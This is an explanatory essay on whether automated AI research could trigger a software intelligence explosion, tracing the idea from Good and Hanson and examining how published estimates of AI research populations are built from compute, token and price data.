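# Whether a Growing Population of AI Researchers Could Drive an Intelligence Explosion, and How the Estimates Are Built

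## The argument from numbers and its premises

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems do so much of the research behind their own successors that years of progress take months or less. People have argued about the idea since the 1960s, and it has recently become a policy issue. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) conclude from preliminary evidence that such an explosion is possible, and they urge governments to prepare for it. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. One way an explosion might happen is through growth in the number of AI researchers, because once a single AI system can do research, a company can run a great many copies of it.

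Suppose a company trains a model that can do an AI researcher's job. Training happens once and produces a file of learned numbers, called weights, from which the company can run as many copies of the model, or instances, as its chips can hold at one time. Suppose the chips hold a thousand copies, and the company sets them all to work on reducing the computing power each copy needs. After a year they find a way to halve it, so the same chips can now hold two thousand copies. The search for the next halving then starts with twice as many copies, though the company hasn't bought hardware or hired anyone. If two thousand copies find the second halving sooner than one thousand found the first, and four thousand find the third sooner still, progress accelerates without outside help.

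The AI population is the number of instances that a given stock of chips can run at once. Writers usually state it in human-equivalent workers, where one such worker is the amount of AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. A software intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software, while the stock of chips and the number of human researchers stay fixed. Unlike the older and more famous argument, the example does not require any copy to be cleverer than a good human researcher.

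### Where the argument comes from

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, set out the older argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. This argument requires only one machine rather than many copies, but that machine must be more capable than any person.

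Good's essay from three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), comes nearer to the argument from numbers. Good proposed to start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, work up to a baby Newton, explain to the resulting machine how it was built, and then have it design a successor that would be bigger and "far more economical". The same money would buy more machines if each were more economical, but Good did not draw that conclusion. He expected machines to communicate so closely that whether there was one or several would be a matter of definition, and he thought it desirable to end up with only one.

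The number of machine workers became part of the argument in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson added them to a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Total labour in his equations is human labour plus the labour of machines intelligent enough to replace a person. While computers are expensive, nobody builds such machines, and wages rise with output. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build the machines for as long as the machines' wages repay their cost, and the number of machines grows as fast as the demand for labour requires. Hanson called this an "intelligence population explosion". With inputs he considered conservative, the doubling time of world output in the model fell from 16 years to 18 months.

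These machines are workers, though, and do not invent anything. Technology and computer prices improve at rates that Hanson fixed in advance, so growth is fast but steady. In one variation, technology improves with production experience, and the model becomes very sensitive. Lowering the share of human labour in production from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, fairly objected that this is not Good's thesis, since Hanson did not model an agent smarter than any human or ask whether such an agent could invent smarter ones. The argument from numbers gives Hanson's workers the job Good had in mind for his machine, which is to invent smarter machines.

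The argument still needs a reason to think that a larger population makes discoveries faster, and growth economics offers one. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, assumed that each person's chance of inventing something does not depend on how many other people there are, so twice as many people invent twice as much. He also assumed that technology limits how many people the land can feed. These assumptions imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself, so population grows much faster than exponentially. Kremer compared this prediction with estimates of world population going back to one million B.C. and found that it roughly holds for most of that time. Growth rose from about 0.0003 percent a year at the start to about 2 percent a year in the 1960s. Among societies that had no contact with one another, those that started with more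 people also had faster technological change.

The pattern breaks after the 1960s, when population growth slows. Kremer explains this by saying that people have fewer children once they are rich enough. AI has no obvious equivalent. Chips replace land and running costs replace farming methods, but a company decides how many copies to run, and it has reason to run every copy that is worth its share of the chips.

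The simple theory, in which more researchers always mean a higher growth rate, also implies that growth should have sped up through the twentieth century as research expanded. The economist Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised economies contradicts this, and proposed a modified model in which long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. In this model ideas get harder to find, so a fixed number of researchers achieves a smaller percentage improvement each year, and only a growing number can keep the pace constant. Jones (1998), in *Growth*, adds that Kremer's million-year record is consistent with this model as well as with the simpler ones. In all of these models, more people find more ideas. An AI population would grow through its own research, and it is an open question whether it would grow fast enough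 to outpace the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

### What the copies share and what they compete for

All these models rely on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea does not limit anyone else's. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, compares a computer with a spreadsheet program. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use a spreadsheet program that was written once. A population of AI copies is an unusually pure case. The copies run from the same weights on the same stock of chips, so when one finds a way to run the model with less compute, every other copy can use it too. Finding it takes the same effort however many copies there are, but the benefit grows with their number. A method that lets the chips run ten percent more copies adds a hundred researchers to a population of a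 thousand and a hundred thousand to a population of a million.

Chips are rival. An hour that a chip spends on one job is lost to every other job, and an AI company has at least three:

- Training compute creates a model.
- Inference compute runs it, and so determines the size of the AI population.
- Experiment compute tests research ideas, for example by training small models with and without some change.

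The thousand copies in the example run on inference compute, but they also need experiment compute to test their ideas. If both come from the same stock of chips, every chip used for experiments means fewer copies can run. Outsiders know little about how companies divide their compute, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report such figures.

A software improvement can help one of these uses without helping another. Inference efficiency is the amount of work of a fixed quality that each unit of inference compute produces, and raising it directly enlarges the population. Training efficiency rises when it takes less compute to train a model to a fixed level of ability, but this adds copies only if the company uses the gain to build a model that is cheaper to run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the Oxford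 research institute Forethought, says the company can either make a faster, cheaper model that is as good as its last one, or make a more capable model that costs the same. OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly the first kind of change.

"Software" in this literature means everything apart from the hardware: the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the scaffolding, meaning the programs around a model that let it use tools or work through a long task. More chips would also enlarge an AI population, and nobody expects the supply to stay fixed. Theorists hold it fixed because new chips typically take years of manufacturing and construction, whereas a company can use improved software for research almost at once. This isolates the question of whether the faster loop, in which better software speeds up research on software, can sustain itself. The answer also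 matters for policy, because many proposals for governing AI rely on tracking hardware, and Forethought warns that rapid software progress would quickly make such measures outdated.

A research population can improve by having more copies work in parallel, by having each copy do the same work in less time, or by having each copy do work that earlier models did badly or not at all. A count in human-equivalent workers doesn't distinguish number from speed, because ten copies at human pace and one copy at ten times human pace both count as ten workers. The single fast copy is much more useful for a task whose steps must be done in sequence.

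Ability is even harder to convert into an equivalent number of researchers. Jones doubts that better human researchers can substitute for a growing number of them over the long run. Schooling makes each researcher more productive by a limited amount, and there is hardly any evidence that the children of educated people learn proportionally faster. Software differs in at least one respect, since every copy of a trained model has the same ability. Chan and colleagues expect an automated workforce to become larger, smarter and faster at the same time. This is plausible, but it makes it easy to attribute gains to the size of the workforce when they came from its ability.

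### Five premises

The argument needs five premises. The first two alone would give a company a huge research staff and a jump in its pace of progress. The third is needed to create a feedback loop, the fourth to make the loop accelerate, and the fifth to keep it going long enough to matter.

1. Existing compute can run a very large research population. Whoever has trained a large model has access to a great many chips, and chips that train a model can generally run copies of it. Chan and colleagues put the potential workforce of a single developer in the millions, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. That proviso carries much of the weight, and it belongs to the question of how to count an AI population.

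2. Its members can do the work that researchers do. Writing code is only part of it; researchers also choose problems, design experiments and judge what the results mean. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the tasks that still need a person "weak links": computers invert matrices at lightning speed, but somebody has to decide which matrix to invert. If every project waits for one human decision, a million copies form a very long queue. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6, an OpenAI model, fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. The tests of this premise are whether more copies can stand in for abler ones, and what the records of AI companies show about the work their systems already do.

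3. Their work enlarges or improves the population. The example made this true by assumption, because the copies worked on nothing except their own running costs. Plenty of AI research has no such effect. A better image generator gives a company something to sell and no new researchers. Forethought also suspects that new abilities have contributed more to recent progress than cheaper versions of old ones, and a gain of that kind may improve the population without adding anyone to it. How fast the population can grow is therefore a separate question from how fast AI improves.

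4. Each round of gains outruns the growing difficulty of the next. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* frames this as a single question: if research effort doubles while the number of chips stays constant, do the algorithms at least double in quality? In the example, the first halving took a thousand copies one year. If the second takes the same total labour, two thousand copies finish it in six months and the third takes three. If each halving takes twice the labour of the one before, every round lasts a year and the pace never changes. If the labour more than doubles each time, the rounds get longer and the loop fades, even though the population is still growing. Yudkowsky compares the threshold to the one in a nuclear reactor, where the reaction grows only if each neutron leads on average to more than one new neutron. On the most pessimistic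 view he describes, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. The growth equation gives the exact condition for acceleration, and measurements of the returns to past research show how likely it is that AI research meets it.

5. Neither coordination, experiments nor elapsed time binds first. Any such loop stops somewhere, so the claim is only that the population gets a long way before one of these stops it.

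Researchers in a large group may duplicate one another's work, but Kremer cites the opposite view, that larger populations allow more specialisation and exchange of ideas. Good wondered in 1962 whether a brain with too many neurons might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can. Which effect is larger depends partly on how far research can be divided among AI copies. Experiments with groups of AI agents also provide some evidence.

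Experiments compete with the copies for chips and may need more chips as models grow, so the supply of compute is a separate question.

Adding researchers may not shorten the wait for results, because a training run can last for months however many researchers are waiting for it. The first nuclear reactor, at Chicago in 1942, shows how much a delay can matter. Its reaction was just above the threshold for sustaining itself and doubled every two minutes, because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Yudkowsky notes that without that delay, a reaction equally far above the threshold would have doubled every tenth of a second.

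## How an AI population is counted

The argument from numbers starts from the premise that existing chips could run a very large research staff. Outsiders cannot count such a staff, so they calculate it, and almost every published calculation has the same form:

AI population = computing work the chips supply in a day ÷ computing work one worker needs in a day

The two quantities must share a unit. Some analysts use operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Others use tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and writes. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one, and 100 tokens make about 75 English words. A model writes one token at a time, including in the notes where a modern model works through a problem before it answers, so the token count roughly measures how much work the model has done.

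Chip purchases, electricity use and the number of messages people send to ChatGPT provide some public evidence of how much computation is available. How much one AI worker needs is much harder to establish, because somebody has to decide how much computation equals a person's working day. Published estimates of the AI population range from about 20,000 workers to several hundred million.

### Counting in brains

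One way to count an AI population is to divide the computing power of the chips that run it by that of a human brain. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, did this for OpenAI in October 2025 to compare the result with a method of its own. It estimated that the chips OpenAI uses to run models perform about 10²⁵ operations a day, and assumed that a brain performs 10¹⁵ a second, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. By this measure, the chips match roughly 100,000 brains.

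The researchers concede that it is hard to estimate how many operations a brain performs. A deeper problem is that a language model may need far more or far less computation than a brain for a given task. The divisor does not depend on the model, so the method gives the same population for a poor model as for an excellent one.

### Counting in tokens

Epoch AI's method compares the number of tokens that OpenAI's models produce with the number equivalent to a person's working day. It estimates the supply of tokens in two ways, one of which starts from hardware. The total stock of chips is equal to about 1.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. About 44 percent of the stock, or 480,000 H100-equivalents, runs models for users. These chips reach only an estimated 5 to 30 percent of their theoretical speed, which gives 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main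 model, probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The other method estimates output from traffic. ChatGPT was sending around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for software developers who connect to the model directly, that is 20 trillion tokens a day. The combined median of the two methods is 19 trillion. As a check, the researchers cite the 35 trillion tokens a day that Google reported for its own models, but this is weaker support than it looks. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) points out that Google's totals very likely include input as well as output tokens. At the article's assumed ratio of eight input tokens to one output token, only about 4 trillion of the 35 trillion would be output.

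The researchers estimated how many tokens one worker needs in two ways. The first used the speed of human thought, which they put at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens a day would support 80 million workers. The second used results from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, so an eight-hour day would take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives a population of 2.4 to 24 million.

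The estimate blends these results because the value of a GPT-5 token relative to a human one varies by task. For example, GPT-5 translates with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, but it seems to need more for programming. The blend has a median of 7 million workers and a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

This median of 7 million is about 70 times the brain-based count of roughly 100,000, not about 500 times as the original post states. Part of the gap arises because the brain-based count assumes 24 hours of work a day, while the token-based count assumes eight. Working around the clock, 116,000 brains do as much as about 350,000 people working eight-hour days, which reduces the gap to a factor of 20. So if 7 million is right, GPT-5 does the tasks it can do with about a twentieth of the computation that the brain estimate allows.

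Chan and colleagues follow the token method in their 2026 estimate, but apply it to AI researchers in particular. They take OpenAI's supply as 10¹³ tokens a day. For the needs of one researcher they turn to a benchmark of AI research tasks, on which models wrote an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The sum is

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers,

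or 20 million. They then allow for an error of about ten times in either direction in the tokens per researcher-day. At 5 × 10⁶ tokens the workforce is 2 × 10⁶, and at 5 × 10⁴ it is 2 × 10⁸, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million.

The range covers only uncertainty about the divisor, because the supply is held fixed. The divisor is the number of tokens a model wrote in the time available, which represents a researcher's day of work only if the model's results were as good as a researcher's. Chan and colleagues assume this when they suppose that an expert-level system will cost about the same to run as today's systems.

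### Converting a training run

The chips that train a model can also run it, so analysts can use the size of a training run to estimate how many copies could run, even for a model nobody has built yet. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did this in 2022 in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He imagined that the first human-level system would arrive around 2036, and took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates AI's computing needs from the brain and other biological comparisons. The system would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ a second to run. With as much computation as training took, the developer could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for about a year each.

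The number of AI copies that can run at once depends on how long training lasted. If training took a year, the chips used for it could run about 300 million copies. Doing the same amount of computation in 100 days would have required more chips, enough to run about 1.2 billion copies.

Karnofsky's figure for the compute needed to run each copy is a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and using the central estimate for that figure alone would cut the population to about 30 million. He notes, however, that using the central estimates throughout would raise his total, since they imply a later system and a bigger training run. A system that is harder to train starts with a larger population because training compute grows faster than the compute needed to run each copy. Under a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla scaling, the best size for a model grows with the square root of the compute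 used to train it. A training run with 100 times the compute therefore produces a model that needs ten times as much compute to run. If the run takes no longer than before, the developer has 100 times as many chips and can run ten times as many copies.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. That is equivalent to at least tens of millions of workers at human speed.

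### Two forecasts for 2027

The best-known population figures come from forecasts about 2027. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Situational Awareness, that a leading company would be able to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. He assumed the company would have computing power equal to tens of millions of A100s, an older Nvidia chip, each renting for about $1 an hour. At the price of GPT-4 Turbo, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so the chips could produce around one trillion tokens an hour. He estimated that a human thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. That gives somewhat under 200 million researchers working day and night, and he set aside half the chips for experiments, which leaves roughly the 100 million he predicted.

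Aschenbrenner expected a supply of one trillion tokens an hour, or 24 trillion a day. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone was already producing 19 trillion a day in the autumn of 2025, which means that much of this supply arrived early. Epoch AI's researchers calculated that 19 trillion tokens a day was equivalent to 7 million workers, while Aschenbrenner got nearly 200 million from his 24 trillion, even though he assumed that they work around the clock. The counts differ mainly because he assumed that each worker needs far fewer tokens.

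The other forecast comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025. Dean projected that by the end of 2027 the leading company would use 6 percent of its compute to run about one million copies of a superintelligent system at 50 times human thinking speed. That is equivalent to 50 million workers at human speed. A more detailed table in the supplement has 600,000 copies writing 430 tokens a second. Dean equates 50 times human speed with 500 words a second, so 430 tokens a second is only about 32 times human speed, and the total falls to 19 million. Both figures depend on a specialised chip that did not exist at the time of writing, and on a division of the company's compute that Dean labels "a best guess not an informed forecast".

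### The input that matters most

The table divides a fixed supply of 10 trillion tokens a day by each forecaster's figure for the tokens in one working day, to show how much the population count depends on that figure.

| Basis for an eight-hour working day | Tokens per worker | Workers supported |
|---|---|---|
| Thought at 100 tokens a minute (Aschenbrenner) | 48,000 | 208 million |
| Thought at 380 words a minute (Epoch AI) | 240,000 | 42 million |
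| Thought at 10 words a second (Dean) | 384,000 | 26 million |
| Average run on AI research tasks (Chan and colleagues) | 500,000 | 20 million |
| Software tasks, low estimate (Epoch AI) | 800,000 | 12.5 million |
| Software tasks, high estimate (Epoch AI) | 8 million | 1.25 million |

The largest estimate is more than 160 times the smallest. By comparison, estimates of OpenAI's token supply based on hardware span a factor of about ten, and the traffic figures narrow that range further.

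The task-based divisors deserve more trust than those based on the speed of thought, because they at least measure what a model used to complete a task. Reports of AI token use at work also support the larger divisors. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts into about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day, or about 5 million output tokens. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, OpenAI researchers use around $600 worth a day, and some use more than $7,000 worth. If the Apple conversion roughly holds for OpenAI, $600 is about 10 million output tokens.

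These tokens help an employee and do not replace one, so their number can't be used directly as a divisor, but it does give reason to doubt the small divisors. If 240,000 tokens made a day's work, each OpenAI researcher would have the help of about 40 full-time colleagues. With Aschenbrenner's 48,000, it would be about 200. It is hard to believe that the agents in use in 2026 provide that much help.

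The supply is also less certain than the agreement between the two routes suggests, because it depends on what the model is doing. For every token it writes, a model has to read stored data about all the preceding text, so long documents slow it down. Epoch AI calculated how many tokens per second all the world's Blackwell chips, a recent Nvidia generation, could produce running Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model. They could produce 20 billion with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000, which is typical of programming agents, and 500 million with 128,000. Research is closer to programming than to casual chat. If OpenAI's chips slowed by the same proportion between 8,000 and 25,000 tokens, Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researchers would fall to about 6 million.

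### What a human equivalent leaves out

By definition, a count in human equivalents covers only tasks the AI can do. Epoch AI points out that current AI cannot do many tasks that people can, however much computing power it uses. The AI population for those tasks is zero.

The restriction still excludes much ordinary work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a test in which AI agents attempt real freelance projects and human evaluators compare their work with a paid professional's. The best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, did acceptable work on 15.8 percent of projects, up from 2.5 percent for the best agent when the test began. The result probably understates what AI can do in AI research, because many of the projects involve animation, architecture or audio. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the institute's publications, includes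 a November 2026 test on its own staff's tasks, which are much closer to research. None of the six models tested, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

The count also doesn't show how much total output a company loses when it runs fewer, faster copies. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. One reading can serve hundreds of copies at once, which is efficient, but each copy then waits while the chip processes the others. Dean works through an example with 1,000 of his hypothetical chips and a model of 10 trillion weights. If each chip serves as many copies as its memory allows, there are 440,000 copies, and each writes 45 tokens a second. If the company instead spreads the weights over groups of ten chips and runs only ten copies on each group, there are 1,000 copies, and each writes 1,350 tokens a second. The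 copies are 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer of them, so total output falls by a factor of about 15.

Aschenbrenner uses a gentler rule, from the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, that a company can replace k³ copies with one copy that is k² times as fast. With k at about 5, he trades his 100 million researchers for one million at 100 times human speed. This seems to count speed twice. The 100 million were already human equivalents, so if each copy starts at five times human speed, as he supposes, there are only 20 million copies. The rule turns these into about 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed, which together do the work of 20 million people. A company might still prefer them for research whose steps must be done in sequence, but the trade would reduce the total work done by four fifths.

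Most of the compute in these estimates is also used for other things. The 19 trillion tokens a day behind the figure of 7 million were largely answers to OpenAI's customers, and the company would have had to close its business to use them all for research. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training and experiments as well as running copies. Dean gives research copies only 6 percent, arguing that more of them would run short of compute for experiments. If OpenAI had followed that plan in October 2025, the count would have been about 950,000 workers rather than 7 million. If it had instead used every chip to run copies, and stopped training, experiments and serving customers, the count would have been about 16 million. OpenAI's fleet had grown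 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents by the end of that year, which would raise each of these numbers by more than half.

### Whether the first experts will be few

All these estimates assume that running a future expert-level AI will take roughly as much compute as running a present model. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questions this in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. Since late 2024, AI companies have been able to get better answers from a model by letting it work longer on each problem. A company might therefore first reach expert level by using an enormous amount of inference compute on every task, and it could then run only a few experts at a time.

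Greenblatt illustrates this with a rough calculation in dollars. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute when he wrote, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour after three years. He assumes that a top human expert costs $300 an hour and that the first AI to match one costs ten times as much, so $15 million an hour pays for 5,000 AI experts running at once. Because they work around the clock, each works about four times as many hours as a person, so together they equal 20,000 human experts, a thousandth of Chan and colleagues' central figure.

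The spending forecast has held up so far. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. The tenfold cost is only an assumption. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 does an hour of a software engineer's debugging for $1 to $10, against $50 to $100 for the engineer. But that estimate covers work the model can already do, while Greenblatt is concerned with the price of work at the limit of its ability. He adds that a company in this position might not run many experts, because it could get more done by spending less on each task and completing more of them.

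Even 20,000 would be a large staff, since the leading AI companies together have around 10,000 employees, by Epoch AI's rough count, and not all of them are researchers. But Greenblatt's figure of 20,000 is based on the whole compute budget. With Dean's 6 percent of that budget, it would fall to 1,200.

A commenter on the post thought human equivalents were a fine simplification for many analyses, but warned that they can leave out important factors. An AI that is slightly better than people at deep conceptual thinking might be ten times better at running many quick experiments, and a single number doesn't show which kind of research would speed up. Greenblatt replied that the count still works as a lower bound once an AI is at least as good as top experts at everything, because it can then replace any of them. He agreed that it might not work for earlier systems, which may matter a great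 deal because they could speed up AI research before they match experts at everything.

Another commenter asked how long the shortage of experts would last. Greenblatt thought three months or less was plausible, because companies have cut the cost of running models very quickly. GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and perhaps about as capable, and OpenAI trained it roughly a year and a half later, so the improvement was about 20-fold a year. He expected AI research to be faster by the time AI experts arrive, and calculated that with a 50-fold improvement a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million in twelve months. At that rate, there would be only about 53,000 after three months. For the shortage to end that soon, the first tens of thousands of AI experts would have to make efficiency improve much faster than 50-fold a year.

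## How fast the population can grow

The size of an AI research population depends on four quantities:

AI research population = chips × work per chip × share given to AI researchers ÷ compute per worker

"Chips" here means raw computing power. Work per chip is the amount of text a given model can produce per unit of that power. The share excludes computing power used to serve customers, train models or run experiments. Compute per worker is the compute a model needs to do one day of research of a fixed quality, and it falls as inference efficiency rises.

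The growth factors of these quantities multiply too. If chips triple in a year and compute per worker halves, the population grows sixfold. Economists often use logarithms so they can add growth rates instead, and state the result in log points per year. A doubling is 0.69 log points, a tripling is 1.10 and a tenfold rise is 2.30, so the sixfold growth is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79.

Chips are an outside input to a company's research because the company buys them with money from customers and investors. The AI researchers can produce better software themselves, so only growth from software is part of the feedback loop.

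### Chips

Epoch AI (2026) compares chips by dividing the number of 8-bit operations each can perform per second by the H100's figure. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

The computing power that chipmakers add to the world's stock each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew about sixfold. Growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI notes that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

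Epoch AI estimates that the total stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The stock has grown faster than the additions because sales rose so steeply in 2023 that new chips soon far outnumbered older ones. That effect fades over time, and if additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Its growth had already slowed to 2.6-fold in the latest year.

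The leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world's. OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase in two years. Epoch AI calculated these figures from the electrical capacity of OpenAI's data centres, which roughly tripled each year. Newer chips do more work per watt, so computing power rose about fourfold a year. The estimates for other companies are less certain. Those for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 range from 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and its other businesses. Anthropic had about 1.2 million.

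According to more recent figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A dollar usually buys about 30 percent more computing power each year, so OpenAI's compute would grow roughly fourfold a year. But chips were scarce in 2026, and by May they cost about 30 percent more to rent than at the start of the year.

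Frontier labs' compute cannot keep growing faster than the world's indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start at 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as total supply. To sustain fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres each year, from a level that may already be $1 trillion.

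### Work per chip

A chip's arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how many agents it can run. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, and arithmetic speed sets the limit. When the model writes, the chip has to read from memory again for every token, so memory speed usually matters more.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) therefore compares chips on memory and on communication between chips as well as on operations. Li used the resulting index and chip sales data to estimate that agentic inference capacity, the amount of work the world's chips could do running AI agents, grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. Raw computing power grew 2.6-fold over the same period. Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives the growth in work per chip, about 1.8-fold.

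Newer chips account for most of that gain, and projecting it forward would be unwise. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Total memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and total arithmetic speed 3.4-fold, and in the long run the slower of the two limits how fast capacity can grow.

Software can also get more work out of each chip. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, which yields 1.6 to 2 times as much output from the same hardware. Such gains are limited. Epoch AI compared its theoretical model with 111 real test runs and found that the chips reached about 65 percent of their peak arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their peak memory speed. Perfect use of the memory would therefore make text generation a little over three times as fast.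 That is probably out of reach, because the 30 percent includes time the chips spend passing data to one another.

### The share given to AI researchers

A company can also run more AI researchers by moving chips from other work. At OpenAI, however, the share of compute going to research and development fell in 2025, to half. Customers are competing for the same chips. The number of tokens that people and businesses use has been growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the capacity to produce them.

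Within research, however, the role of AI agents is growing rapidly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled their use of coding agents about every month, measured at the prices customers pay. At that rate, use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, but the company would run out of chips well before then. If 1,000 researchers each use $600 worth a day, the typical figure reported for OpenAI, the total is $600,000 a day. OpenAI plans to spend about $137 million a day on compute in 2026, so eight more doublings would use up the whole budget.

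A company can make its population of AI researchers grow very fast for some months by giving them a rising share of its chips. This cannot sustain growth for years, because the share cannot exceed 100%.

### What falling prices show

Outsiders can't see how much computation a company needs for a day of AI research, so analysts use prices instead. They choose a score on a benchmark, which is a standard test for AI models, and find the cheapest model that reaches that score at each date. The change in price over time shows how fast that level of performance is getting cheaper.

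In March 2025 Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a given score on a test fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. They compared prices per token, which don't reflect that some models write more tokens to reach the same answer. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, instead compared the cost per question on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents. The average fall was smaller, at 13-fold a year. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for the games and 16- to 19-fold for mathematics.

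The price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but two years later it falls only 4.7-fold a year. This probably explains part of the wide spread in the 2025 figures, because a trend measured just after a score is first reached covers the period when the price falls fastest.

Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors catch up. When that premium shrinks, the price falls but the computation required stays the same, so the developer can't run any more copies than before. The steep early fall in prices is therefore weak evidence for Greenblatt's hope that a shortage of AI experts would last only a few months. Subsidies can also make prices fall faster than the computation behind them. Nils Lehr, a reader of the article, pointed out that investors cover large losses at AI companies, and expected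 the curve to be much flatter if those losses were added to the price.

In log points, the fall in price is a sum:

fall in price = cheaper hardware + more efficient software + thinner profit margins

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tries to isolate the middle term. It looks only at open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so competition should keep margins thin. After removing the fall in hardware prices, it finds a remainder of 1.17 log points a year, which means software let the same hardware do about 3.2 times as much work each year.

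*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers 3,208 models from 86 providers, finds a much slower fall in prices. Statistical agencies track software prices by following the same product from month to month. That method shows AI prices falling only 0.10 log points a year, because it misses new models that do the same work for less. When Zhu instead compared models of equal estimated ability, the fall was 0.73 log points a year, or about half. This is still far below the 13-fold figure, probably because Zhu tracks prices across the market, whereas Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that is good enough.

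| Estimate | Improvement per year | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|
| Same model over time (Zhu) | 1.1-fold | 0.10 |
| Models of equal ability (Zhu) | 2.1-fold | 0.73 |
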